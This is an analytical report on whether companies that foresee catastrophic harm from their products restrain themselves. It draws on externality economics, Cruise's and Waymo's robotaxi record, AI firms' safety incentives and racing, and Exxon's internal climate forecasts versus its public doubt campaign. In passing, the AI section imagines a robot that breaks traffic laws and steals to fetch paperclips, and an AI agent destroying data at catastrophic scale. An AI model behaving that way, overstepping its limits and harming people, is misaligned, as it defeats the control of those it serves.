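# Do Firms That Foresee Catastrophic Harm from Their Products Restrain Themselves?

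## What counts as foreseeing a catastrophe, and what counts as restraint?

Many people assume that a firm will not knowingly cause a disaster, because disasters bring lawsuits, drive customers away and lead governments to step in. If they are right, society can leave much of the work of preventing catastrophe to the firms that know their products best. This matters in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where some companies warn that the systems they are building could do harm on a very large scale. We can test the assumption against older industries, where firms learned early that a profitable product was doing serious damage and had to decide what to do.

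OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) says that selling products that pose no risk to society is generally in a firm's economic interest, since people would not pay much for a car without working brakes. But it adds that firms racing to build similar products may rush them to market with less safety work. Seven years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended self-regulation by AI firms at the Dreamforce technology conference while calling fears about AI justified (Martin, *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*, 2026). Economists lean the same way about business in general. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), cite a 2022 survey in which 47% of the leading financial economists surveyed said profit maximization does not create significant costs for outsiders, and 30% said it does.

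The car without brakes is a persuasive example because bad brakes endanger the person who pays for the car. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use a harder case, Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers too. A pedestrian who buys nothing from Volkswagen cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) has a similar limit. In its model, companies that build on AI models want safer ones because safety failures cost them money, and competition between those companies generally raises investment in safety, but the model leaves out catastrophic risk.

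Self-interest can also fail to protect the firm itself. Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US central bank, told Congress in 2008 that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would best protect their own shareholders (Los Angeles Times, *What the oracle didn't see*). Those banks misjudged a danger to themselves. The problem is different when a firm judges a danger correctly and sees that most of the harm will fall on others.

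### How a harmful choice can pay

Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that a firm's activity imposes on people outside its dealings and that the firm does not pay. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an illustration in 1920, though he did not use the term. The paper includes catastrophic risk among the possible externalities of AI. A catastrophic externality is so large or irreversible that no firm could pay for it, and the most extreme would harm civilization as a whole.

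A small invented example shows how the sums can come apart. A factory makes a coating that will earn its owner $100 million. The process also releases a chemical that will do $300 million worth of damage to the health of people downstream. A filter costing $20 million would catch all of it. (All the amounts are in today's money, and the example ignores the benefit to people who buy the coating.)

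| Choice | Owner | People downstream | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop production | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Produce with the filter | +$80 million | $0 | +$80 million |
| Produce without the filter | +$100 million | −$300 million | −$200 million |

The owner does best by leaving the filter out, but that is the worst choice for society as a whole. Society does best if the owner installs the filter and keeps producing. Economists use the term abatement for continuing to make a product while paying to reduce its harm. Where abatement is cheap and works, a firm can avoid most of the damage and keep most of the profit, so refusing to abate is often stronger evidence of a lack of restraint than refusing to stop production.

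Pigou proposed a tax. If the government charged the factory $300 million for releasing the chemical, the owner would buy the filter without any appeal to conscience. But somebody has to know that figure, and Faivre and Cen concede that external costs are often hard to estimate. In the early years of a new product, the only people able to estimate them may work for the factory.

### When does the threat of punishment work?

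Governments rarely tax a harm at its full cost, so three outside forces are supposed to make up the difference. Lawsuits make the firm compensate its victims, regulation forbids or restricts the harmful activity or punishes the firm for it, and a damaged reputation loses the firm future business once people learn what it did. Deterrence is the combined effect of these expected lawsuits, rules and lost business on the firm's decisions. Shapira and Zingales point out that each force has weaknesses, and that people trust the combination because the weaknesses do not all coincide. For example, victims can still sue when an industry has too much influence over its regulator, and customers can still leave when the courts are slow.

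Reputation is probably the most overrated of the forces that might restrain firms. Shapira and Zingales explain that it works only if someone discovers the harm and spreads the news, the public believes it, and enough customers, workers or investors care enough to take their business elsewhere. Externalities are by definition harms to outsiders, and studies that Shapira and Zingales summarize suggest that firms suffer little loss of reputation for mistreating outsiders, compared with firms that mistreat the people they have contracts with.

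The three forces fit into one rule, which Shapira and Zingales take from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime and punishment. A firm that cares only about profit will go ahead with a harmful choice if

B > π × (L + R)

where B is the gain from the harmful choice, π is the probability that others detect the harm and punish the firm, L is the legal penalty and R is the cost of the lost reputation. The threat deters only if the right-hand side is larger. Since B measures the gain over the next-best option, in the factory example it is the $20 million saved on the filter and not the whole $100 million profit. A threat too weak to close a factory may still be strong enough to buy a filter.

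Penalties usually arrive years after the decision, and this is where discounting comes in. A sum due in the future is worth less today, because a smaller sum invested now would grow to match it. Its present value is

PV = F / (1 + r)^t

where F is the future sum, r the yearly rate of return and t the number of years. Take a penalty of $1 billion due in 33 years, at 9.8% a year, which was roughly the return on short-term US government debt in 1984. Dividing $1 billion by 1.098 multiplied by itself 33 times gives about $46 million. If the factory's owner puts the chance of punishment at one in four, the threat is worth about $11 million, less than the price of the filter. So the owner leaves the filter out, even though the penalty has a face value more than three times the harm.

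The result depends heavily on both numbers. At a discount rate of 9.8%, the owner would buy the filter only if the chance of punishment seemed higher than about 44%. At 4%, the same penalty has a present value of about $274 million, and a chance of a little over 7% would be enough. Two owners who know the same things about the harm could therefore make opposite choices because one cares more about the distant future or faces a different interest rate.

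The π in the rule is the chance of punishment as the firm's managers see it at the time. They can lower it by keeping the firm's findings secret, which also delays any punishment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, observes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. In the rule, delay reduces the present value of the penalty, and poor traceability lowers π. Diffuse harm also lowers π, because each victim loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

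Real firms do not follow this rule alone. Askell and colleagues call the purely profit-seeking firm an abstraction, because the people who run firms and work in them care how their products affect others. They use it as a worst case because they think motives other than profit will rarely work against safety. That seems a little generous, since managers who sincerely believe that their product does great good have a reason besides money to carry on.

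### Grades of foresight

Almost every disaster looks foreseeable afterwards, so comparing firms fairly requires a strict standard. In this report, a firm foresaw harm if its own records or statements show that people inside it knew its product was probably doing serious harm or would probably do so. An outside critic's warning, even a correct one, counts only if somebody in the firm took it seriously.

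Evidence that a firm foresaw harm varies in strength. The weakest is an untested suspicion, such as a factory doctor noticing an unusual run of illness or an engineer writing a worried memo. A suspicion proves little about what the firm knew, but it marks the point at which managers could have paid for a study. Managers who refuse to pay for one deliberately keep the firm's knowledge at the level of suspicion. An internal finding is stronger evidence, because the firm's own scientists have measured the harm or have checked and accepted someone else's measurement, though they may not know how many people it will affect. A quantified forecast adds the size and timing of the harm, such as the number of extra cancers a year or the degrees of warming by a given decade.

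Some cases are hard to place on this scale. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies had more than a suspicion, but their tests had not shown that the harm was probable, so a strict reading of "probably" would leave them out. That would be a mistake for the largest harms, because even a one-in-twenty chance of a catastrophe is serious. When the possible harm is extreme, a firm counts as having foreseen it if the firm knew the chance was not negligible.

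What counts as foresight also depends on who in the company knew. A toxicologist may understand a danger fully while the summary that reaches the executives omits the worst of it. "The company knew" can mean that people in one laboratory knew, or that the people with the power to stop production did. Only the second case tells us much about how firms choose.

### Grades of restraint

Restraint means giving up, limiting, delaying or cleaning up a profitable activity because of its harm, before being compelled to. A firm that drops a product nobody buys any more has not shown restraint, and neither has one that installs a filter because a judge ordered it to. A firm that installs the filter before any order, because it expects to lose in court, has shown restraint. This counts even if the motive is selfish, since the assumption relies on selfish motives.

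Stopping is the strongest form of restraint. Askell and colleagues give the example of a company that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties. A firm can also limit the activity, for instance by capping the speed of its self-driving cars or by releasing an AI model to a small group of users first. Abatement, such as the filter in the factory example, reduces the damage without changing the scale of the business.

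Two further responses are weaker because neither reduces the harm by itself. The first is to disclose what the firm knows, which lets other people protect themselves or press for action. AI executives' warnings about their own products are an example; Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that the same people were giving them before they had AI companies. The second is to ask for rules, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did when they called for safety measures in September 2026, according to Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*. Such a request can be sincere. Microsoft had earlier asked for regulation of facial recognition, and Askell and colleagues explain why a company might want such rules: safeguards may not repay their cost if the company faces neither liability for misuse nor a rule against it. But a request for rules should not count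 as restraint if the firm goes on selling exactly as before.

Doing nothing, which includes expanding production, comes last. Promises are harder to classify. Some AI developers have published what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take certain precautions if its models reach certain abilities. Such a commitment becomes restraint only once the condition is met and the company gives something up to keep its word.

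### Four questions for every case

The same four questions can be put to an oil company, a chemical maker or an AI developer:

1. What did people in the firm know, and when did they know it?
2. Which options did they have on the table?
3. Which one did they choose?
4. What later changed the choice?

The second question keeps us from judging a firm by an option that nobody had at the time. It also identifies cases where managers had a cheap remedy available, as DuPont's did in 1984 when they discussed a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. The fourth question separates restraint from compulsion. Many firms eventually stopped, but if a court, a ban or a better substitute came first, their stopping is weak evidence that foresight works as a safeguard.

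Most of the harms these questions apply to were far smaller than civilization-scale. A poisoned water supply, for example, is a catastrophe for the people who drink from it but not for the rest of the world. The closest to that scale are climate change and damage to the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In both cases, ordinary commercial products changed the atmosphere for everyone on Earth, and no company could have paid for the damage. Even these harms built up over decades, which gave governments time to respond that a faster disaster might not allow.

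The size of the harm also changes the deterrence rule in two opposite ways. A court cannot take more from a firm than the firm owns, so once damages exceed the firm's assets, further harm does not strengthen the deterrent. But a large enough disaster would also hurt the firm's own managers, shareholders and customers, which a poisoned river seldom does.

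## Why might self-interest keep AI firms away from catastrophe?

A careless AI company could lose customers, court cases, staff and permission to operate long before a disaster large enough to ruin its managers and shareholders. The case for trusting self-interest rests mostly on these ordinary losses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

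### What carelessness could cost

Askell and colleagues explain that economists who study product safety generally accept that the market rewards it, provided buyers can tell safe products from dangerous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to try AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down at once, so a system that takes orders so literally would never be given anything important to run.

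Lawsuits add to the cost of an accident, and insurers may charge a careless firm more or refuse to cover it. A regulatory backlash could also hurt firms that did nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear power, where people felt the effects of poor safety locally and many countries turned against the whole technology. This risk gives firms a reason to watch one another. Askell and colleagues mention the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. They also note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government rules.

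Staff can also punish a firm by leaving. According to Askell and colleagues, technology workers have already shown they care about the social effects of what they build, and research talent may become scarce enough to give the firms that have it an advantage. After a catastrophe, executives would have to live in the same damaged world as everyone else.

The "do well by doing good" school of corporate governance turns such reasons into a general rule. Its followers hold that a company that treats workers, customers and neighbours well will earn more for its shareholders, at least in the long run. Askell and colleagues similarly conclude that a company should see safety as in its own interest, provided it looks far enough ahead and expects to keep dealing with customers and regulators who reward safety.

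The drug industry gives some support to the view that self-interest can restrain firms. Getting a new medicine to market first is valuable, yet drug companies do not generally compete by abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market pressure together make established industries pay for more of the harm they do. Entering a market late also has advantages, since a firm can learn from the leader's research and face clearer rules. Some scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

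### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor fit these incentives into a wider account of how AI will develop. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They think most of the danger comes from using AI rather than from inventing better models. If so, slow adoption gives firms and governments time to notice failures and correct them. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than twenty years to improve through practice and correction, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. A similar cycle took only a few hours for AlphaZero, a program that learned games such as chess by playing against itself.

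On accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "in many cases, market forces will provide an adequate incentive", and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. They list American industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and garment making, in which companies competed by skimping on safety because they could push the costs onto other people. These races ended once regulation made the companies bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect any AI arms race to be "sector specific" and want each sector's regulators to deal with it. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Their claim is more modest than the assumption that firms will restrain themselves, since it relies on regulators as well as the market.

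Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence from AI itself is a comparison of four self-driving car companies. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had a reputation for caution and the best safety results. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and critics often accused Tesla of testing its software on its own customers. Uber had to sell its unit and Cruise was about to close, while Waymo led the market. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety contributed to commercial success, though they reach no conclusion about Tesla.

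### What the arguments need

All these arguments work best when the harm is visible to outsiders, traceable to one firm, soon enough that discounting does not shrink the penalty much, and survivable. A harm is survivable if customers, courts and governments are still there to respond and the firm still has something to lose. The arguments depend on these features to different degrees.

| What the firm fears | Who must see the danger | Must it point to one firm? | If the first accident is a catastrophe |
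|---|---|---|---|
| Losing customers | Buyers | Yes | Too late |
| Lawsuits | Victims and courts | Yes | Damages stop at what the firm owns |
| Regulatory backlash | Voters and officials | No, the industry is enough | Too late |
| Losing staff | People inside the firm | No | Can still work if they leave beforehand |

Even expert buyers can struggle to see the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals used even though they had every reason to avoid one that didn't work. The tool, made by the hospital software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in testing but was no use in a real emergency.

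The backlash argument has a different weakness, because the firm that causes an accident bears only part of the resulting loss. Suppose an industry has five firms of equal size, and an accident at one leads to rules that cost the industry $10 billion. The firm at fault loses $2 billion and its competitors lose the other $8 billion. That firm has a selfish reason to count only its own $2 billion when it decides how much to spend on preventing the accident. The backlash is therefore partly an externality itself, which is why bodies such as the nuclear institute need some way to hold their members to a standard.

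Staff are unusual because they can act before anything goes wrong, by leaving. But they have to know about the danger and have somewhere better to go, and those who leave will often be the ones who worried most. Losing them may hurt the firm financially without making it safer.

### Testing the example of Waymo and Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped but did not detect her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024). The state revoked Cruise's permit and the company temporarily stopped all its operations, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

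This accident met all four conditions about as well as an accident can. It happened on a public street, the injury was immediate, the car belonged to one company, and the authorities were fully able to respond. Even so, Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal road safety regulator, and later admitted to a false record meant to influence the investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. There is little reason to expect a firm that conceals an injury on a city street to be candid about a harm that only its own scientists can detect.

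The $500,000 fine was trivial for General Motors, which had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring the business, and at that rate the fine equaled less than five hours of savings. Losing the permit was the serious penalty because it took away the whole business at once.

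It is less certain that the accident caused Cruise's demise. General Motors executives insisted for more than a year afterwards that they remained committed to the company (Mathews 2024). When they stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, they cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Their announcement, *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024), does not mention the crash. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's account that losing the permit was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, but it makes the accident one cause among several. Four companies are also a small sample from which to draw a rule.

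Waymo prospered. It was giving 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI makes self-driving cars possible*) and more than half a million by November 2026 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). But the company, which had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them the following May after its cars drove into construction zones. The federal regulator counted 13 such cases in April and May alone (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*). Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix and resumed freeway rides in late July.

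The problem returned on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from every freeway in the state from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction closure incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets too. That wider pause looks like genuine restraint, since California's order did not apply in those markets, but Waymo had just seen from the ban what other regulators might do.

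Customers seem to have played a small part. Waymo had a sluggish summer after the recall, but Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, its busiest month there. The road workers in Waymo's path and the woman whom the Cruise car dragged were in danger whether or not they were customers. For both companies, the strongest pressure came from a state agency that could take away permission to drive. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation in self-driving "small but helpful", which seems to understate it. They do recognize the constant threat of losing a licence as a check on these companies, but self-driving supports their optimism about other kinds of AI only where some authority has a similar power.

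### Where the usual incentives weaken

Askell and colleagues argue that AI firms have the same kinds of incentive to avoid harm as other companies, but that these appear weaker than in most industries. Customers cannot inspect a complex AI model, just as they cannot check an aircraft's software. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor way to learn if an accident may be irreversible. Developers may also misjudge the danger and spend too little on preventing it. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and firms that dislike one country's rules can move to another. Some of the people at risk have not been born yet, so they cannot penalize the firms.

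Competition can then weaken whatever incentive remains. In the race that Askell and colleagues describe, one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which lowers its competitors' chances of finishing first, so they cut their spending too. The companies may all end up in roughly the same position as before, but with more dangerous products. The argument assumes that finishing first brings a real advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit may not hold for AI.

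Seven years later, Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure as a market failure, in which a company that delays a model for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. One of their examples of an externality is the use of an AI system to make sexual images of someone without their consent, where the victim bears the psychological and social harm.

Harm from a general AI model is also much harder to trace than the harm in San Francisco. Cruise ran the car that dragged the pedestrian, so there was little doubt about which company was responsible. Bengio and colleagues explain that responsibility for harm from a general AI model may be spread among its developer, the company that built an application on it, the organization that deployed it and the person who used it. Victims may struggle to connect their injury to a particular design choice, partly because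 companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work over the long term.

General models also somewhat weaken the idea that arms races stay within particular sectors. A few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. A transport regulator can take a robotaxi off the road but has no authority over a bank's use of the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that regulators should control each use separately, which is reasonable if failures are small and do not all happen at once. They concede that regulators might be too late to intervene if adoption were very rapid, though they had seen no such adoption in high-stakes tasks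 when they wrote.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Critics blame these for many social ills, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on them more heavily. But researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do, so nobody can attribute that harm to a product the way they can attribute a crash to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor say that market forces were arguably insufficient in this case and that regulators were slow. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

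Experts on AI risk are more worried about competition than the normal-technology view would suggest. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks. On average, they put the chance that competition would lead to catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if organizations and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a purely financial disaster could qualify. The figures are judgments, not measured frequencies. With practical safety measures in place, the estimate for competition fell to 10% or less, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that ordinary regulation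 can do a lot to reduce risk. But the experts also judged that the developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI risks were not the people most exposed to them, which Saeri and colleagues say leads to misaligned incentives.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on self-interest to prevent the largest disasters. They acknowledge that a company might become so powerful that its bankruptcy would be little comfort, because "it might take down civilization with it". They imagine a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale when it misbehaves. They propose to keep any company from gaining that much control and to make society better able to withstand failures.

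## What did Exxon know about global warming, and what did it do?

It is far harder to punish a company for global warming than for an accident like Cruise's. Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas spreads through the atmosphere and warms the planet over decades, so nobody can tell whose fuel caused a particular flood. The largest public collection of one company's warming forecasts comes from the oil company Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

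James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's Management Committee in July 1977 that carbon dioxide would warm the planet and could eventually endanger humanity, according to the Inside Climate News investigation on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Exxon then spent about $1 million over three years on its own research into carbon dioxide, out of a total research budget of $300 million a year. The work included using the company's tankers to measure carbon dioxide in the oceans. The motive was partly commercial. In a 1980 communications plan, which the historian of science Geoffrey Supran quoted to the Senate Budget Committee, Exxon explained that the research mattered because governments might limit the burning of fossil fuels.

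### How accurate were the forecasts?

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), compared the company's forecasts with how the climate later changed. They examined 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that company scientists wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014. Twelve of these documents and papers, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 temperature forecasts detailed enough to test. Company scientists produced 12 of the forecasts with models they built or ran, usually with university researchers, and took the other four from outside work.

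The simplest test compares the forecast rate of warming with the observed rate up to 2019. But someone who understands the climate perfectly can still fail that test by misjudging how much fuel people will burn. Supran and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which asks how much warming each forecast implied for a given amount of extra heating:

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the extra heating from human activity, in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the heating from doubling carbon dioxide. A forecast passed if it differed from the observations by no more than the margin of error.

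Ten of the 16 forecasts passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast. If each graph or table is counted only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. The share of accurate forecasts is therefore between 63% and 83%, depending on the test and how the forecasts are counted. Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% means perfect agreement with the observations and zero means the forecast did no better than assuming that the temperature would stay the same.

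| | Forecasts reported by company scientists | Academic and government forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill score | 67% (72 to 75% for the company's own models) | 69% |
| Uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |

The earliest forecast, from 1977, predicted too much warming and did worse on the second test than assuming no change. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to read their account of the company's motives with some care, but it matters less for the forecasts, which anyone can compare with the temperature record.

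Company scientists were also right about when the warming would become detectable. In eleven documents from 1979 to 1985, they estimated when human-caused warming could be distinguished from natural variation, and their middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected a human effect.

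### What Exxon's managers read

In November 1982, M. B. Glaser, an environmental affairs manager at Exxon's research company, sent colleagues a briefing on the greenhouse effect. His cover note, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (1982), records that the briefing had circulated widely among Exxon management. Managers could draw on it when talking to outsiders but were not to give out copies.

Exxon's planners expected carbon dioxide in the air to double by about 2090. Their best estimate was that this would warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1°C, according to the summary in Climate Files' *1982 Memo to Exxon Management about CO2 Greenhouse Effect*. In the full briefing, which one of Exxon's lawyers later attached to a court filing, the *Affidavit of Justin Anderson* (2020), the planners projected a rise of about 10°C at the poles. They also warned that if the Antarctic ice sheet melted, the sea could rise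 by five metres and flood Florida and Washington. They called this one of the "potentially catastrophic events that must be considered", though they thought such melting would take centuries. They wrote that slowing the warming would require major reductions in fossil fuel burning, and that some scientists feared the effects might be irreversible by the time anyone could measure them.

On the scale of foresight, this is a quantified forecast that reached people who could act on it. The planners were much less sure about the damage than about the warming, and wrote that a small temperature rise might even help farming in some regions. But they treated catastrophe as a real possibility, which is enough to count as foresight when the possible harm is this large.

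An Exxon manager, Morey O'Loughlin, had already asked in 1981 whether the greenhouse effect made the company's forecasts of fossil fuel use up to 2030 unrealistic. The draft reply, also in Anderson's filing, was that the changes by 2030 would be "well short of catastrophic" and probably too small to "trigger otherwise non-economic responses". In other words, Exxon's researchers did not expect the harm to justify giving up profitable fuel before 2030. Roger Cohen, one of the scientists who reviewed the draft, agreed about 2030 but warned that the effects could eventually be catastrophic for a large part of humanity.

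### What the public heard

Exxon was open about its early research. In September 1982 Cohen wrote that the company's results agreed with the scientific consensus that doubling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level would warm the Earth by 3.0 ± 1.5°C. His team had tested a theory that evaporation at the equator would greatly limit the warming and found that extra warming at the poles made up the difference. Cohen knew that Exxon's main business might lead newspapers to report the results, but he argued for publishing them because suppressing them would breach the company's "ethical credo on honesty and integrity". Exxon scientists later published their forecasts in journals.

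Exxon's public relations strategy, however, was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect, according to a 1988 internal memo that Supran and colleagues quote. Exxon and Mobil were founding members of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group formed in 1989. In the early 1990s the coalition told politicians and journalists that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. Yet a memo that Mobil drafted for the coalition in 1995 described the basic science as "well established" (Common Dreams, 2016).

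In 1999 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as the product of "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, claimed in 2015 that the models were not good enough to show how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide. In 1982 Exxon itself had projected a difference of 1.3°C. According to Supran and colleagues, company scientists had never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur or would be impossible to tell apart from natural changes.

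The company also seems to have used climate forecasts in its own planning while it questioned them in public. *New Documents Expose Exxon's Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence* (Regunberg, 2026) describes a 1992 company paper on how a changing climate would affect offshore oil operations in the north. The article is an advocate's account of evidence from a lawsuit, and no court has yet ruled on that evidence.

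### Who else knew?

Other companies and industry groups also knew about possible warming. Drawing on other researchers' work, Supran and colleagues date this awareness to the 1950s at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, and to the 1960s in the coal industry. Electric utilities, the French oil company Total, General Motors and Ford were aware by the 1970s. This awareness ranged from suspicion to firmer knowledge.

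Shell also knew about global warming by the 1980s. Its analysts thought the changes might be "the greatest in recorded history", according to Franta (2018). In a 1988 report, Shell researchers warned that once people could detect the warming, it might be too late to counter it effectively. They still saw no need for immediate action and recommended more research into energy policy.

Many companies knew of the danger, so the carelessness of one company's managers cannot explain what happened. Oil producers, coal producers and carmakers all had reason to expect their competitors to continue as before.

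### What could Exxon have done?

Exxon could have shifted its investments, told the public plainly what its scientists expected, supported a carbon price, or carried on. People inside the company had at least raised the first option. In 1979 a vice president asked a summer intern, Steve Knisely, to study how warming might affect fuel use. Knisely later recalled thinking that the vice president wanted support for investing in cleaner energy (SEJ's *Exxon Confirmed Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models*). Exxon employees also considered how climate change should affect decisions about new extraction as early as 1981, according to a former employee's email described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Former Exxon Employee Says Company Considered Climate Risks as Early as 1981* (2015).

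Warnings about carbon dioxide did not stop investment in oil sands. In 1982, Mobil's chief executive wrote an article that warned about carbon dioxide from oil sands and supported nuclear and renewable energy. By 2008, ExxonMobil held 1.87 billion barrels of oil sands reserves, more than five times what the company had in 1982, according to Inside Climate News' *Mobil's Chief Executive Warned of CO2 From Oil Sands Fuels in 1982*. Producing that oil releases about 17% more carbon dioxide than producing conventional crude.

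ExxonMobil later paid for research on making fuel from algae, but this may not be evidence of restraint. According to Regunberg, the company spent nearly half as much on advertising the research as on the research itself. Joseph Weissman, a scientist in the program, testified that he had told the company its claims in one press release were "patently false".

Even a sincere decision to produce less oil would have achieved less than it seems. If one producer withdraws oil from the market, the price rises. Buyers then use a little less, but other producers pump more. For a company that supplies a small part of the market, the share of the withdrawn oil that the world actually goes without is roughly

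d / (d + s)

where d is the percentage by which buyers cut their consumption when the price rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which other producers raise their output. Suppose, purely for illustration, that d is 0.3 and s is 0.6. The share is then one third. A company that left 300 million barrels in the ground would reduce world consumption by 100 million barrels, and its competitors would sell the other 200 million. It would lose the profit on all 300 million, while its competitors gained both sales and a higher price.

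This is a much worse bargain than the filter in the factory example, which stopped all of the damage for a fifth of the profit, and Exxon had no comparable device. The planners in 1982 calculated that, for the same heat, oil released about 18% less carbon dioxide than coal, and gas about 32% less than oil. They rejected switching to the cleaner fuels because they thought supplies were too limited in the long run. DuPont and other makers of ozone-damaging chemicals at least had some prospect of selling a substitute.

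A carbon price would have applied to every producer's fuel, so Exxon would have sold less oil but would not have lost its place to a less scrupulous competitor. Coal companies would have paid more than oil companies for the same amount of heat. If Exxon had told the public what Glaser's readers knew, other companies also could not have cancelled the effect by pumping more oil, though other members of the coalition could have continued the campaign of doubt without Exxon.

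Competition is therefore a fairly good excuse for continuing to drill but a poor one for the public campaign, because the campaign opposed rules that would have bound Exxon's competitors too. The more plausible motive for the campaign is the concern in the 1980 communications plan that limits on fossil fuels would shrink the whole market. Casting doubt on the science also made punishment less likely and delayed any that might come.

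### ExxonMobil's defence

When Massachusetts sued in 2019, ExxonMobil called the complaint baseless and the state's investigation politically motivated, Energy Voice reported. Anderson's affidavit replies in more detail, accusing the state's attorney general of quoting the old documents selectively, and some of its examples support the charge. The attorney general had cited a 1980 Exxon forecast as evidence that the company compared global warming to "nuclear holocaust or world famine". In that passage, Exxon's scientists were reporting an outside workshop's view that warming was *less* serious than either and that society could adapt to it. The attorney general had also attributed a 1979 study to the company without mentioning that an intern wrote it.

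Anderson also points out that Exxon's planners recommended patience in the 1982 briefing. They thought serious problems were unlikely before the late twenty-first century, and they called large changes in energy use "premature" because of the harm to the world's economies. According to Climate Files, Exxon similarly argued in its 1981 position statement that there was enough time to study the problem. Many scientists outside the company also wanted more research before governments acted.

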